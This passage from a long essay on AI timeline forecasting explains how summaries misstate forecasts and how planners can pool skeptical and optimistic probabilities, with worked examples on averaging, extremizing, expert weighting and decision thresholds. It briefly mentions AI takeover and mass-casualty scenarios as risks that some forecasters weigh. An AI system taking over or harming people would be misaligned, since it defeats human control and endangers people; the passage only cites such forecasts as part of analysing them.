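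Voss's article also gets the 2027 date wrong, because Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year often comes before the median, because advanced AI can't arrive much sooner than now but could arrive decades later. Lifland's August forecast for an automated coder, for example, gave a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after October 2070. When the scenario was launched, Astral Codex Ten described it as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast. Journalists who presented 2027 as a confident prediction therefore made the project sound more certain than it was, and others later exaggerated how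 much the project had pushed back its dates.

The milestones in the table need as much care as the dates. Kokotajlo's forecast moved earlier after METR's report, even though his August and November dates both fall in 2027. The November date is for a harder milestone, which in August he thought only 50% likely before 2029. Lifland's median for the same milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027.

The choice of period can also reverse the trend a summary reports. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2030 by November 2020, and 2027 by December 2022. A summary that starts in 2018 would show his median moving decades closer, while one that covers only January 2025 to January 2026 would show it slipping from 2027 to December 2030. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) reports that only Benjamin Todd moved to an earlier date in 2025, but that everyone who changed a forecast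 between January and April 2026 did so. A summary of 2025 alone would therefore report growing doubt that AGI is near, while a summary of those four months would report growing confidence.

### Missing conditions

The title of the project's November update says it looks as if the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all, but the text adds a condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The authors also call for a pause. If they get one, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher, and that would not prove them wrong.

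The forecast was a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. A reader who accepts 50% if there is no major slowdown, but sees a 30% chance of one long enough to rule out arrival before 2028, should forecast 0.7 × 50%, or 35%.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the project had been unclear about this condition until August. Its supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, while some of the forecasters assumed maximum speed. The January and April dates in the table are therefore not strictly comparable with the later ones. The new condition can't explain the November change, though, because the project had settled it by then.

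In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, but the institute attached a different condition to that date. It assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. The forecast is therefore a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 if the condition holds, and roughly 80% of that, or 40%, without the condition.

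| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The chance now reaches 50% in the late 2050s, so quoting 2050 without the condition makes the panel's forecast seem several years earlier than it was.

### What the date refers to

In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about two decades earlier than the panel's, but they were forecasting different events. The institute's AGI has to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. It also has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Kokotajlo's AGI has to match top experts at virtually every cognitive task, but a company could keep it secret and run it at any price.

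These definitions explain little of the gap. Suppose the first AI to meet Kokotajlo's definition costs 100 times as much as human labor. If costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, that AI would meet the institute's price limit in two to three years. His definition also requires more ability, which should make his date later. So most of the gap is a real disagreement about AI.

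Comparing forecasts that use different definitions can also suggest a trend that may not exist. In the institute's 2022 tournament, according to Hadshar, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In 2026, superforecasters gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median of 2047 if it arrives by then, which implies about 40% by 2047. The probability seems to have doubled in four years, and some of the increase may be real, but the 2022 question depended on Bostrom's opinion and the 2026 question on a panel's. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, used a third test, which requires an AI to pass as human before judges who are trying to tell it apart from a person in the top 5%, and that person can consult experts.

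A summary can also misstate what a question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panelists would choose a slow, moderate or rapid scenario in 2030, but initially reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to choose "slow". Commenters on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thank it for correcting its report after critics pointed this out. The panel's figures of 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one are therefore only a rough guide to how likely its members thought those scenarios were.

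News headlines can confuse events that are much further apart. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of the Guardian's January story, opens with a sentence about when AI will be able to code autonomously. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes that kind of milestone from an effect on the physical world, a point of no return, an AI takeover and everyone's death. A forecaster can expect fast coding progress and still think the last of these is unlikely.

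### Which experts to quote

Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. A summary will therefore put AGI a few years away if it quotes only company leaders, but decades away if it quotes only the panel. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* separately reviews forecasts from five kinds of experts and finds none especially reliable. It concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, though many experts disagree.

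Voss relies on François Chollet, Gary Marcus, Melanie Mitchell and the hardware researcher Tim Dettmers, who all doubt that today's approach will soon lead to AGI. Voss also cites a March 2025 survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But that survey question didn't include a date, so someone who expects researchers to find a better method within three years could give the same answer as someone who expects AGI in 2100.

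Even an accurate score can support either side, depending on what it is compared with. Voss treats GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 as support for skepticism, because Astra scored 99.9% with a more helpful harness. But the best models scored below 1% in March, and compared with that, 62.7% supports the optimists.

### Interests on both sides

AI companies that are raising money or selling shares benefit when investors expect fast progress. Their critics have interests too. Yann LeCun founded AMI Labs, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and is building an alternative to the language models he criticizes. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*. Marcus is known for doubting neural networks and Kokotajlo for predicting fast progress.

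Evaluators and journalists also have interests. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Mother Jones reports that METR depends on them for access and that some of its staff have close social ties to their employees. During the assessment, Anthropic offered a job to one of the METR report's co-authors, who declined. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI.

A speaker's stake in a claim makes the statement weaker evidence, but doesn't make it false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has doubled its pace of research, and the company then announces that it has. Suppose also that the company would announce a real doubling 90% of the time. How far the reader should update depends on how often the company would make the same announcement without having doubled its pace.

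| Chance of the announcement if false | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 20% |

In the last row, the company would have made the announcement either way, so the reader learns nothing and stays at 20%. "They would say that" can be a reason to ignore a claim, but not to believe the opposite.

The AI Futures Project uses similar reasoning to give some weight to AI company researchers who expect full automation of coding by 2029. If nobody at the companies expected it by then, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the forecasts of those who do expect it are weak evidence in its favor.

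Forecasters can sometimes use a biased source by looking only at how its answers change. In surveys, Anthropic's employees first said that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast, and seven months later they said 4 times. The reported gain in speed grew 12-fold, from 25% to 300%. If employees had reported three times the true gain in both surveys, the true gain would also have grown 12-fold. But the method fails if people exaggerate more as they grow fonder of the tools. The project's forecasters assumed slower growth than the surveys implied.

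The best way to deal with a conflict of interest is to find evidence that doesn't depend on the person who has it. Levent Alpöge's job at Anthropic is no reason to doubt his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because independent software has checked it. When no such check exists, an outsider can at least make the claim testable, as Redwood Research did with Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027. It defined the term and worked out what progress would have to look like before then.

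### False balance

A writer who tries too hard to be fair can make the opposite mistake of false balance, giving a refuted claim the same space as a well-supported one. The best-known research on it is about climate change. For *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to human causes of global warming and to the idea that natural variation explained it all, even though climate scientists largely agreed that people were contributing.

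Readers may overestimate how divided experts are even when a summary states how many take each side. In experiments that the psychologist Derek Koehler published in 2016, participants saw how many experts took each side of a question. Those who also read a comment from an expert on each side thought the experts were more divided than did those who saw only the counts.

The comparison with climate science only works for questions that evidence has settled. For example, a summary shouldn't give equal space to the claim that AI can't discover anything in mathematics. But evidence hasn't settled when AI will automate AI research or how much economic growth will follow, so a summary that treated doubt about those questions like denial of climate change would be one-sided.

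For open questions, readers also need to know how common each view is. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. It then explains that even among people who worry about AI takeover, expecting an overthrow so soon is unusual, and most think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

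### Checking a summary

The quickest check is to write down the event, definition, condition and date behind every forecast.

| Forecast as quoted | Event and definition | Condition | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 2034 | Superintelligence, apparently on Lifland's assumptions | Unclear at the time | January 2026, with newer forecasts from April |
| Intelligence explosion in 2027 | AI alone is worth more to a company than the best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
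| AGI in 2050 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all desk work, at a limited price | Most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | April–May 2026 |

The author should also state the strongest opposing case in terms its holders would accept. Williams does this well. Before explaining his doubts about imminent superintelligence, he presents growing time horizons, new mathematical proofs and METR's findings as serious evidence. He also rejects the comforting idea that people who expect superintelligence soon are charlatans. Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration could summarize their opponents' arguments well too, so the standard is realistic.

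A fair summary of the case for short timelines shows where its supporters disagree. Zvi thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. A summary that used only Kokotajlo's group to represent the optimists would omit this disagreement.

The last check is to name a finding that would change the conclusion. Before METR's report, even the fastest of the AI Futures Project's model forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. METR's estimates implied a speedup of about that size, so the forecasters had a clear reason to change their dates. If Anthropic's promised analysis shows that most of the speedup came from extra staff and chips, the forecasters should move their dates later again. A skeptic who thinks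 Anthropic was mainly catching up should be equally ready to change their view if OpenAI or Google measures a lasting twofold speedup in its own models.

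## How to weight skeptics and optimists in one forecast

Even a fair summary can leave a planner with forecasts that disagree. Suppose three people put the chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2032 at 70%, 30% and 5%. To set one budget, the planner needs a pooling rule, a formula that combines several probabilities into one. For these three forecasts, common rules give results ranging from 5% to 81%.

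| Pooling rule | Result | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 35% | One of the three has the right view, but nobody knows which |
| Median | 30% | One answer may be a wild mistake |
| Average of log-odds | 27% | All three have the same evidence and differ through random error |
| Multiplied odds, starting from 50% | 5% | Each has separate evidence, and all began at 50% |
| Multiplied odds, starting from 10% | 81% | Each has separate evidence, and all began at 10% |

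Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the three answers correspond to odds of 7/3, 3/7 and 1/19. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result as multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root. The product is 1/19 and its cube root is about 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the correct rule for combining forecasts depends on where the forecasts came from. Multiplying the odds is correct if everyone started from the same probability and then saw separate evidence, provided the starting probability is counted only once. Someone who started at 10% and now says 30% has seen evidence in favor, so the combined forecast can be higher than any single forecast. This rule seldom suits AI timelines, because the forecasters mostly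 read the same reports.

The practical choice is usually between the plain average and the average of log-odds. They differ most when someone gives a very low probability, because averaging log-odds gives that forecast a lot of weight, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out. If the third forecaster had said 0.5% instead of 5%, the plain average would have dropped only from 35% to 33.5%, but the average of log-odds from 27% to 15%. The larger drop is an improvement if the third forecaster knows something the others don't, but a mistake if they are just overconfident.

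The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the plain average when one expert is right and nobody can tell which. One commenter gives a counterexample in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10. The plain average is then about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter says that medians and averages of log-odds have consistently beaten plain averages on Metaculus questions.

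Both sides of that argument can be right about different groups. Members of the same camp usually share their evidence and their picture of how AI affects the world, so their forecasts differ mostly because of noise, and a median or an average of log-odds is a good way to combine them. A skeptic and an optimist have different pictures, at most one of which is close to the truth, so a plain average of their forecasts is a better default.

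### Averaging dates

Timelines add a complication because a forecast covers many dates and its probabilities have to add up to 100%. The table shows two invented forecasts of when AI will be able to do most office work.

| | Before 2030 | 2030s | 2040 or later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 70% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Skeptic | 5% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| Plain average | 37.5% | 22.5% | 40% | 100% |
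| Average of log-odds, one period at a time | 26% | 22% | 34% | 82% |
| Geometric mean, rescaled to 100% | 28% | 33% | 39% | 100% |

Averaging the log-odds one period at a time leaves the total 18 percentage points short of 100%. Rescaling fixes the total but gives the 2030s a 33% chance (last row), although neither forecaster gave them more than 25%. Each forecaster gives a low probability to the period the other favors, so the rule moves probability into the middle.

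Averaging forecasters' dates is worse than averaging their probabilities. Suppose an optimist has a median of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2027 to 2032, while a skeptic has a median of 2060 and an 80% interval from 2045 to 2100. Averaging their dates gives a median of 2044 and an interval from 2036 to 2066, which implies only a 10% chance by 2036. But the optimist gives a 90% chance by 2032, so averaging the probabilities gives at least 45% by then. A planner who used the averaged dates would prepare for the 2040s, which neither forecaster considers the most likely time.

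There is evidence that this method makes forecasts too confident. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports an analysis of 33 studies in which experts gave ranges for unknown quantities. In 18 of the studies, averaging the ends of the experts' ranges produced combined ranges that failed a standard accuracy test.

### Why averages tend to be underconfident

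*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites two proofs that plain averages of probabilities are, on average, too close to 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*.

Errors in individual forecasts pull their average toward the middle, even if overestimates and underestimates are equally common. This is partly because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best possible forecast is 99%, a forecaster can overestimate by at most one point but underestimate by up to 99. Using the median avoids this pull.

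The other reason also affects the median. A forecaster who knows they are missing some evidence will sensibly stay closer to 50%, but the group as a whole may have most of that evidence. Suppose four people start at 50%, and each moves to 60% after seeing a separate piece of evidence. Their average is 60%, but someone with all four pieces would multiply the odds and reach 84%.

Baron and colleagues correct for both effects by "extremizing" the average, which means pushing it away from 50%:

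new probability = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

where p is the average and a is a number above 1. With a at 2.5, the value they use as an illustration, an average of 35% becomes 18%.

A planner should be reluctant to extremize forecasts of AI timelines. The formula treats 50% as the starting point before any evidence, but most people start far below that on something like explosive growth. If two forecasters start at 10%, see separate evidence and both rise to 25%, the correct combined forecast is 50%. Extremizing with a = 2 would lower their average to 10%, which is where they both started.

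The correction also depends on the forecasters having different information, but in this debate they share much of their information. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, in its model, a small push toward the extremes is more likely to help than to hurt, though it isn't guaranteed to help. Baron and colleagues later found cases in which the best value of a was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* criticizes the need to choose a, and too few questions about AI's long-run effects have been resolved to choose it well.

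### How much a good record should count

So far every forecaster has had the same weight. Giving more weight to the better ones often makes the combined forecast worse, even though it seems like it should help. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that simple averages have repeatedly beaten more sophisticated weighting.

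Weights estimated from a short record depend heavily on luck. Suppose two equally good forecasters start with equal weights, and each resolved question favors one of them at random by 2 to 1. After five questions, there is a 3 in 8 chance that one of them will have a weight of at least 89%. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes a result by Smith and Wallis that if the best weights are nearly equal, estimating them can add more error to the forecast than weighting removes.

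Weights also go out of date. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists sudden changes in what is being forecast as another cause, and AI had one in 2024, when progress sped up. Todd writes that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he had corrected this by the end of the year and was more accurate afterwards. Weights based on his early errors would undervalue his later forecasts.

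A planner who still wants to use records can apply Bayes' rule to the weights:

new weight = old weight × probability given to what happened,

rescaled so that the weights add up to 100%. On the Olympiad question, forecaster A gave 8.6% to what happened and forecaster B gave 2.3%. Equal weights of 50 and 50 therefore become 79 and 21, since 8.6 / (8.6 + 2.3) is 0.79. Both thought the event unlikely, but B was much more surprised.

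Several questions would justify a bigger shift than one if they were independent. Multiplying the experts' leads on the 2022 tournament's four AI benchmarks gives about 65 to 1, which would then move equal weights to 98 and 2. But if the four results have a correlation of 0.8, they provide only as much evidence as about 1.2 independent results. Raising the average factor per question to the power of 1.2 gives about 3.4, which moves equal weights to 77 and 23. This correction is rough, but it shows that four related questions can justify no larger shift than one.

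Learning the correlations between experts' information from data is impractical. According to *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022), the number of resolved questions needed to find a nearly optimal way of combining forecasts grows exponentially with the number of experts when their information can be correlated in any way. Far fewer questions are enough if the experts' information is independent once the outcome is known.

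### Testing experts before weighting them

Engineers and scientists often have to rely on expert judgment about things nobody can measure. Roger Cooke's "classical model" weights experts by how well they answer test questions.

1. Each expert gives ranges for the quantities of interest and for some test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the organizers will find them out.
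2. The organizers check whether the true answers fall inside each expert's ranges about as often as they should. If seven of ten answers fell outside an expert's 90% ranges, the expert would score almost zero, because an accurate expert would have such bad luck only about once in 110,000 tries.
3. They also score how informative the ranges are, so an expert can't do well just by giving very wide ones.
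4. They multiply the two scores, drop experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff, and weight the rest by the product.

Colson and Cooke tested these weights on questions they had held back. The weighted combinations did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only about one time in 1,000 if the methods were equally good. But the gain came from narrower ranges, which were about twice as informative as those from equal weights but less accurate. Cooke was testing his own method, and some earlier tests by other researchers had found no significant advantage.

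This seems to contradict the combination puzzle, but differences in accuracy between experts may explain why the results differ. Equal weights do well when the forecasters are about equally good. In Cooke's studies, the best expert on a panel was usually far more accurate than the worst, so there was more to gain from dropping the worst ones.

To use the method on AI timelines, a planner could ask both camps for forecast ranges for quantities that will be known within a year. Some questions should be about ability, such as the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index or the success rate of OpenAI's agents on day-long tasks. Others should be about adoption, such as the share of businesses using AI in the Census Bureau's survey. The planner should score the two sets separately, because someone who understands AI models may know little about how hospitals buy software. With only a few results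 in each set, it would be sensible to move the weight only part of the way to the formula's answer, for instance from 50 to 65 when the formula gives 79.

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their long-run views, so the weights on skeptics and optimists should be closer to equal for an event decades away than for one next year.

### Forecasters who share their sources

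Ten forecasters who agree are less impressive if all of them got their views from the same chart. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. For n equally good forecasters whose errors all have the same correlation r with one another,

equivalent number of independent forecasters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

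In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, Kahn (2012) derives the same expression for how much a group's evidence exceeds one member's. Averaging cancels the part of the error that differs between people but leaves the part they share.

| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
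| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, ten forecasters provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that figure above 1.25. One new independent source is therefore more useful than another hundred forecasters who read the same reports.

Forecasts within each camp often share evidence, so they shouldn't be counted as independent. The AI Futures Project and Davidson both revised their views in November because of one METR report, and most of that report's key evidence is secret. If METR misread that evidence, both revisions were wrong for the same reason. Many optimists also rely on METR's time horizons. On the skeptical side, Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model all use the same formula, and Penn Wharton also kept one of Acemoglu's inputs. Economists and computer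 scientists who expect slow adoption often cite the same history of electric motors. The two camps also share some sources, since Naam, a skeptic, and the optimists both use the Epoch index.

Giving every forecaster equal weight favors whichever camp publishes more. Suppose ten optimists each give 60% and two skeptics each give 10%. The average of all twelve is 52%. If the correlation within each camp is 0.8 and the camps are independent of each other, the ten optimists are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters and the two skeptics to 1.1. Weighting the camps by those numbers gives 36%, close to the 35% from weighting them equally.

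Nobody can measure the correlation r for people forecasting a one-time event. A practical substitute is to ask which single discovery would prove most of a group wrong. If there is an obvious answer, such as an error in METR's time horizons, the correlation is high. Agreement alone doesn't prove a high correlation, because people with separate evidence also tend to agree when the evidence is good.

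### A forecast built link by link

A planner can also weight skeptics and optimists differently at each step from chips to economic growth. Suppose a ministry that pays unemployment benefits wants to estimate the chance that AI will put many office workers out of work by 2032. For simplicity, assume this would require AI to be able to do most office work and firms to adopt it rapidly. The numbers in this example are invented.

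| | AI has the ability | Rapid adoption, given the ability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Skeptic | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Equal weights at each link | 55% | 35% | 19% |
| Optimist weighted 70% on ability, skeptic 70% on adoption | 65% | 25% | 16% |

Averaging the two final answers, 48% and 3%, gives 26%. Weighting each link separately gives 16%. The planner might choose unequal weights because optimists have a better record on AI's abilities and skeptics have a slightly better one on the economy, but the 70% weight is still a judgment.

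The weights explain only about 3 points of the 9-point difference. Even with equal weights, averaging each link separately and then multiplying lowers the answer from about 26% to 19%. The optimist is above average on both links and the skeptic is below average on both, so the average of their products is higher than the product of their averages.

The missing 6 points come from how the weights would change if the ability arrived. The optimist gave this an 80% chance and the skeptic 30%, so Bayes' rule would shift their weights from equal to 73% and 27%. The chance of rapid adoption would then be 46% instead of 35%, and 55% times 46% is about 26%, which matches the average of their final answers. Averaging the final answers therefore treats being right about ability as a reason to trust someone more about adoption, while pooling link by link with weights fixed in advance does not.

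A skeptic who is wrong about what AI can do probably deserves somewhat less weight on adoption, but not none. They may still be right about hospital budgets and licensing laws. But if they expect slow adoption because they think agents will stay unreliable, very capable agents would undermine that forecast too. The planner can allow for this by setting the adoption weights as if the ability has arrived. Raising the optimist's weight on adoption from 30% to 50% in that case gives a combined forecast of 65% × 35%, or 23%.

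Another drawback of working link by link is that the answer depends on how finely someone divides the chain. Adding links usually lowers the product, because people tend to forget that later links become more likely once the earlier ones have held. Each probability has to be conditional on all the earlier links holding, and a planner should use only as many links as there are real disagreements.

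### Signposts for changing the weights

Forecasters rarely admit that an old forecast was wrong if they can reinterpret it. A planner can prevent this with signposts, which are measurable events with deadlines and probabilities that both camps have given in advance. A signpost is useful when the camps disagree about it. If both give it 90%, the result will hardly change the weights. Todd's forecast that 12% of work tasks will involve AI by 2027 could become a signpost if a skeptic gave a probability for the same event.

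The next table uses real measures, but the probabilities are invented. The Epoch index was 167 in September 2026 and had been rising by about 14 points a year. The Census Bureau's figure was 24.6% in early October. The starting weights come from the link-by-link forecast.

| Signpost | Optimist | Skeptic | Optimist's weight now | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index reaches 185 by the end of September 2027 (ability) | 60% | 15% | 70% | 90% | 52% |
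| Census adoption reaches 40% by early October 2027 (adoption) | 50% | 10% | 30% | 68% | 19% |

If the forecasters' own probabilities stay the same, the new weights change the chance of mass layoffs as follows.

| | Adoption signpost met | Adoption signpost missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ability signpost met | 33% | 15% |
| Ability signpost missed | 25% | 11% |

The adoption signpost matters more here. If AI models improve quickly but adoption is slow, the planner ends up at 15%, slightly below the original 16%. Most AI news is about new models, so a planner who followed the news instead of the signposts would probably raise the forecast instead of lowering it.

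In practice, the forecasters would revise their probabilities as well as their weights, and the planner should ask them for new ones. The planner also has to decide in advance what to do if a source stops publishing, the Census Bureau changes its question, or AI companies deliberately pause. A signpost missed because of a pause would be weak evidence of who understood the technology better.

### Preparing for something unlikely

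A forecast of 16% means that mass layoffs by 2032 probably won't happen, but the ministry may still be right to prepare. Suppose preparation costs C and would avoid a loss of L if the event occurred. Preparing is worthwhile, on average, if

probability > C / L.

The table applies this rule to three invented options for the ministry.

| Preparation | Cost | Loss avoided | Worthwhile if the chance is above |
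|---|---|---|---|
| Draft emergency rules and train a small team | $10 million | $200 million | 5% |
| Hire and train extra staff | $60 million | $300 million | 20% |
| Retrain office workers in advance | $700 million | $1 billion | 70% |

At 16%, only the cheapest option, drafting the rules, is worthwhile. The ministry can justify it without believing that layoffs are likely, because the rules cost $10 million and have an expected benefit of $32 million. It would need a much higher probability to justify retraining workers who may never need new jobs.

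The choice of pooling rule matters only when it moves the forecast across a decision threshold. Averaging the final answers gave 26%, and working link by link gave 16%. Both support the emergency rules and neither supports the retraining, so only the decision about extra staff depends on the method. Tammet and colleagues make a similar point about two forecasts of 30% and 80%. The formulas they consider give answers from 55% to 86%, but several of them lead to the same decision if the threshold is 50%.

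The forecast rises above 20% in both cases where the adoption signpost is met, so the ministry could wait until October 2027 and hire the staff only if the signpost has been met. Waiting makes sense if the ministry can finish hiring and training in time. If that takes three years and layoffs could begin in two, the ministry has to decide before it knows whether the signpost will be met.

This is how a skeptic such as Williams can consistently want the fast forecasts to count in collective decisions. But acting early isn't always the better choice, because preparing for an event that doesn't happen can do damage, which C has to include. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice about radiologists, they would have had a shortage that took years to fix.

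The rule can also justify almost any spending if L is large enough. With a loss of $100 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance would justify spending $100 million, although nobody can tell whether such a chance is one in a million or one in a billion. A planner should be more cautious when the case depends on a tiny probability than when it depends on 16%. The planner should also check that the preparation would prevent the loss, because the threshold doubles if it would prevent only half.

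### Whether the numbers are too precise

All these weights are guesses, including the 70% that the optimist got on ability. Multiplying them to get 16.25% makes them look like data, so a finance minister who sees the result may not ask where it came from.

The objection is right about the decimals, and reporting a range fixes the problem. Suppose the planner thinks the optimist could reasonably get a weight of 50% to 90% on ability and 10% to 50% on adoption. The chance of both then ranges from 8% to 26%. Some researchers go further and keep a set of probabilities instead of choosing one. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of ways to resolve disagreements between forecasters, covers this approach.

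A range is often enough to make a decision. The range from 8% to 26% is above the 5% threshold for emergency rules and below the 70% threshold for retraining. It includes the 20% threshold for extra staff, so better information about adoption would be worth paying for. Allowing for errors in the forecasters' own probabilities would widen the range, and if it reached below 5%, the emergency rules would also be in doubt.

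People who refuse to use numbers still weight the two sides. A ministry that does nothing because "experts disagree" is acting as if the chance were below 5%, which in this example means siding almost entirely with the skeptic. If the weights are written down, others can object to one and calculate how much changing it would alter the forecast.

The more serious danger is that a planner who already knows which budget is affordable may adjust the weights until the forecast fits it. Writing the weights down before multiplying the links makes this harder, and so does publishing the equal-weight result beside the chosen one. The ministry would then report the equal-weight 19% as well as its chosen 16%, and explain why it gave the skeptic more weight on adoption.
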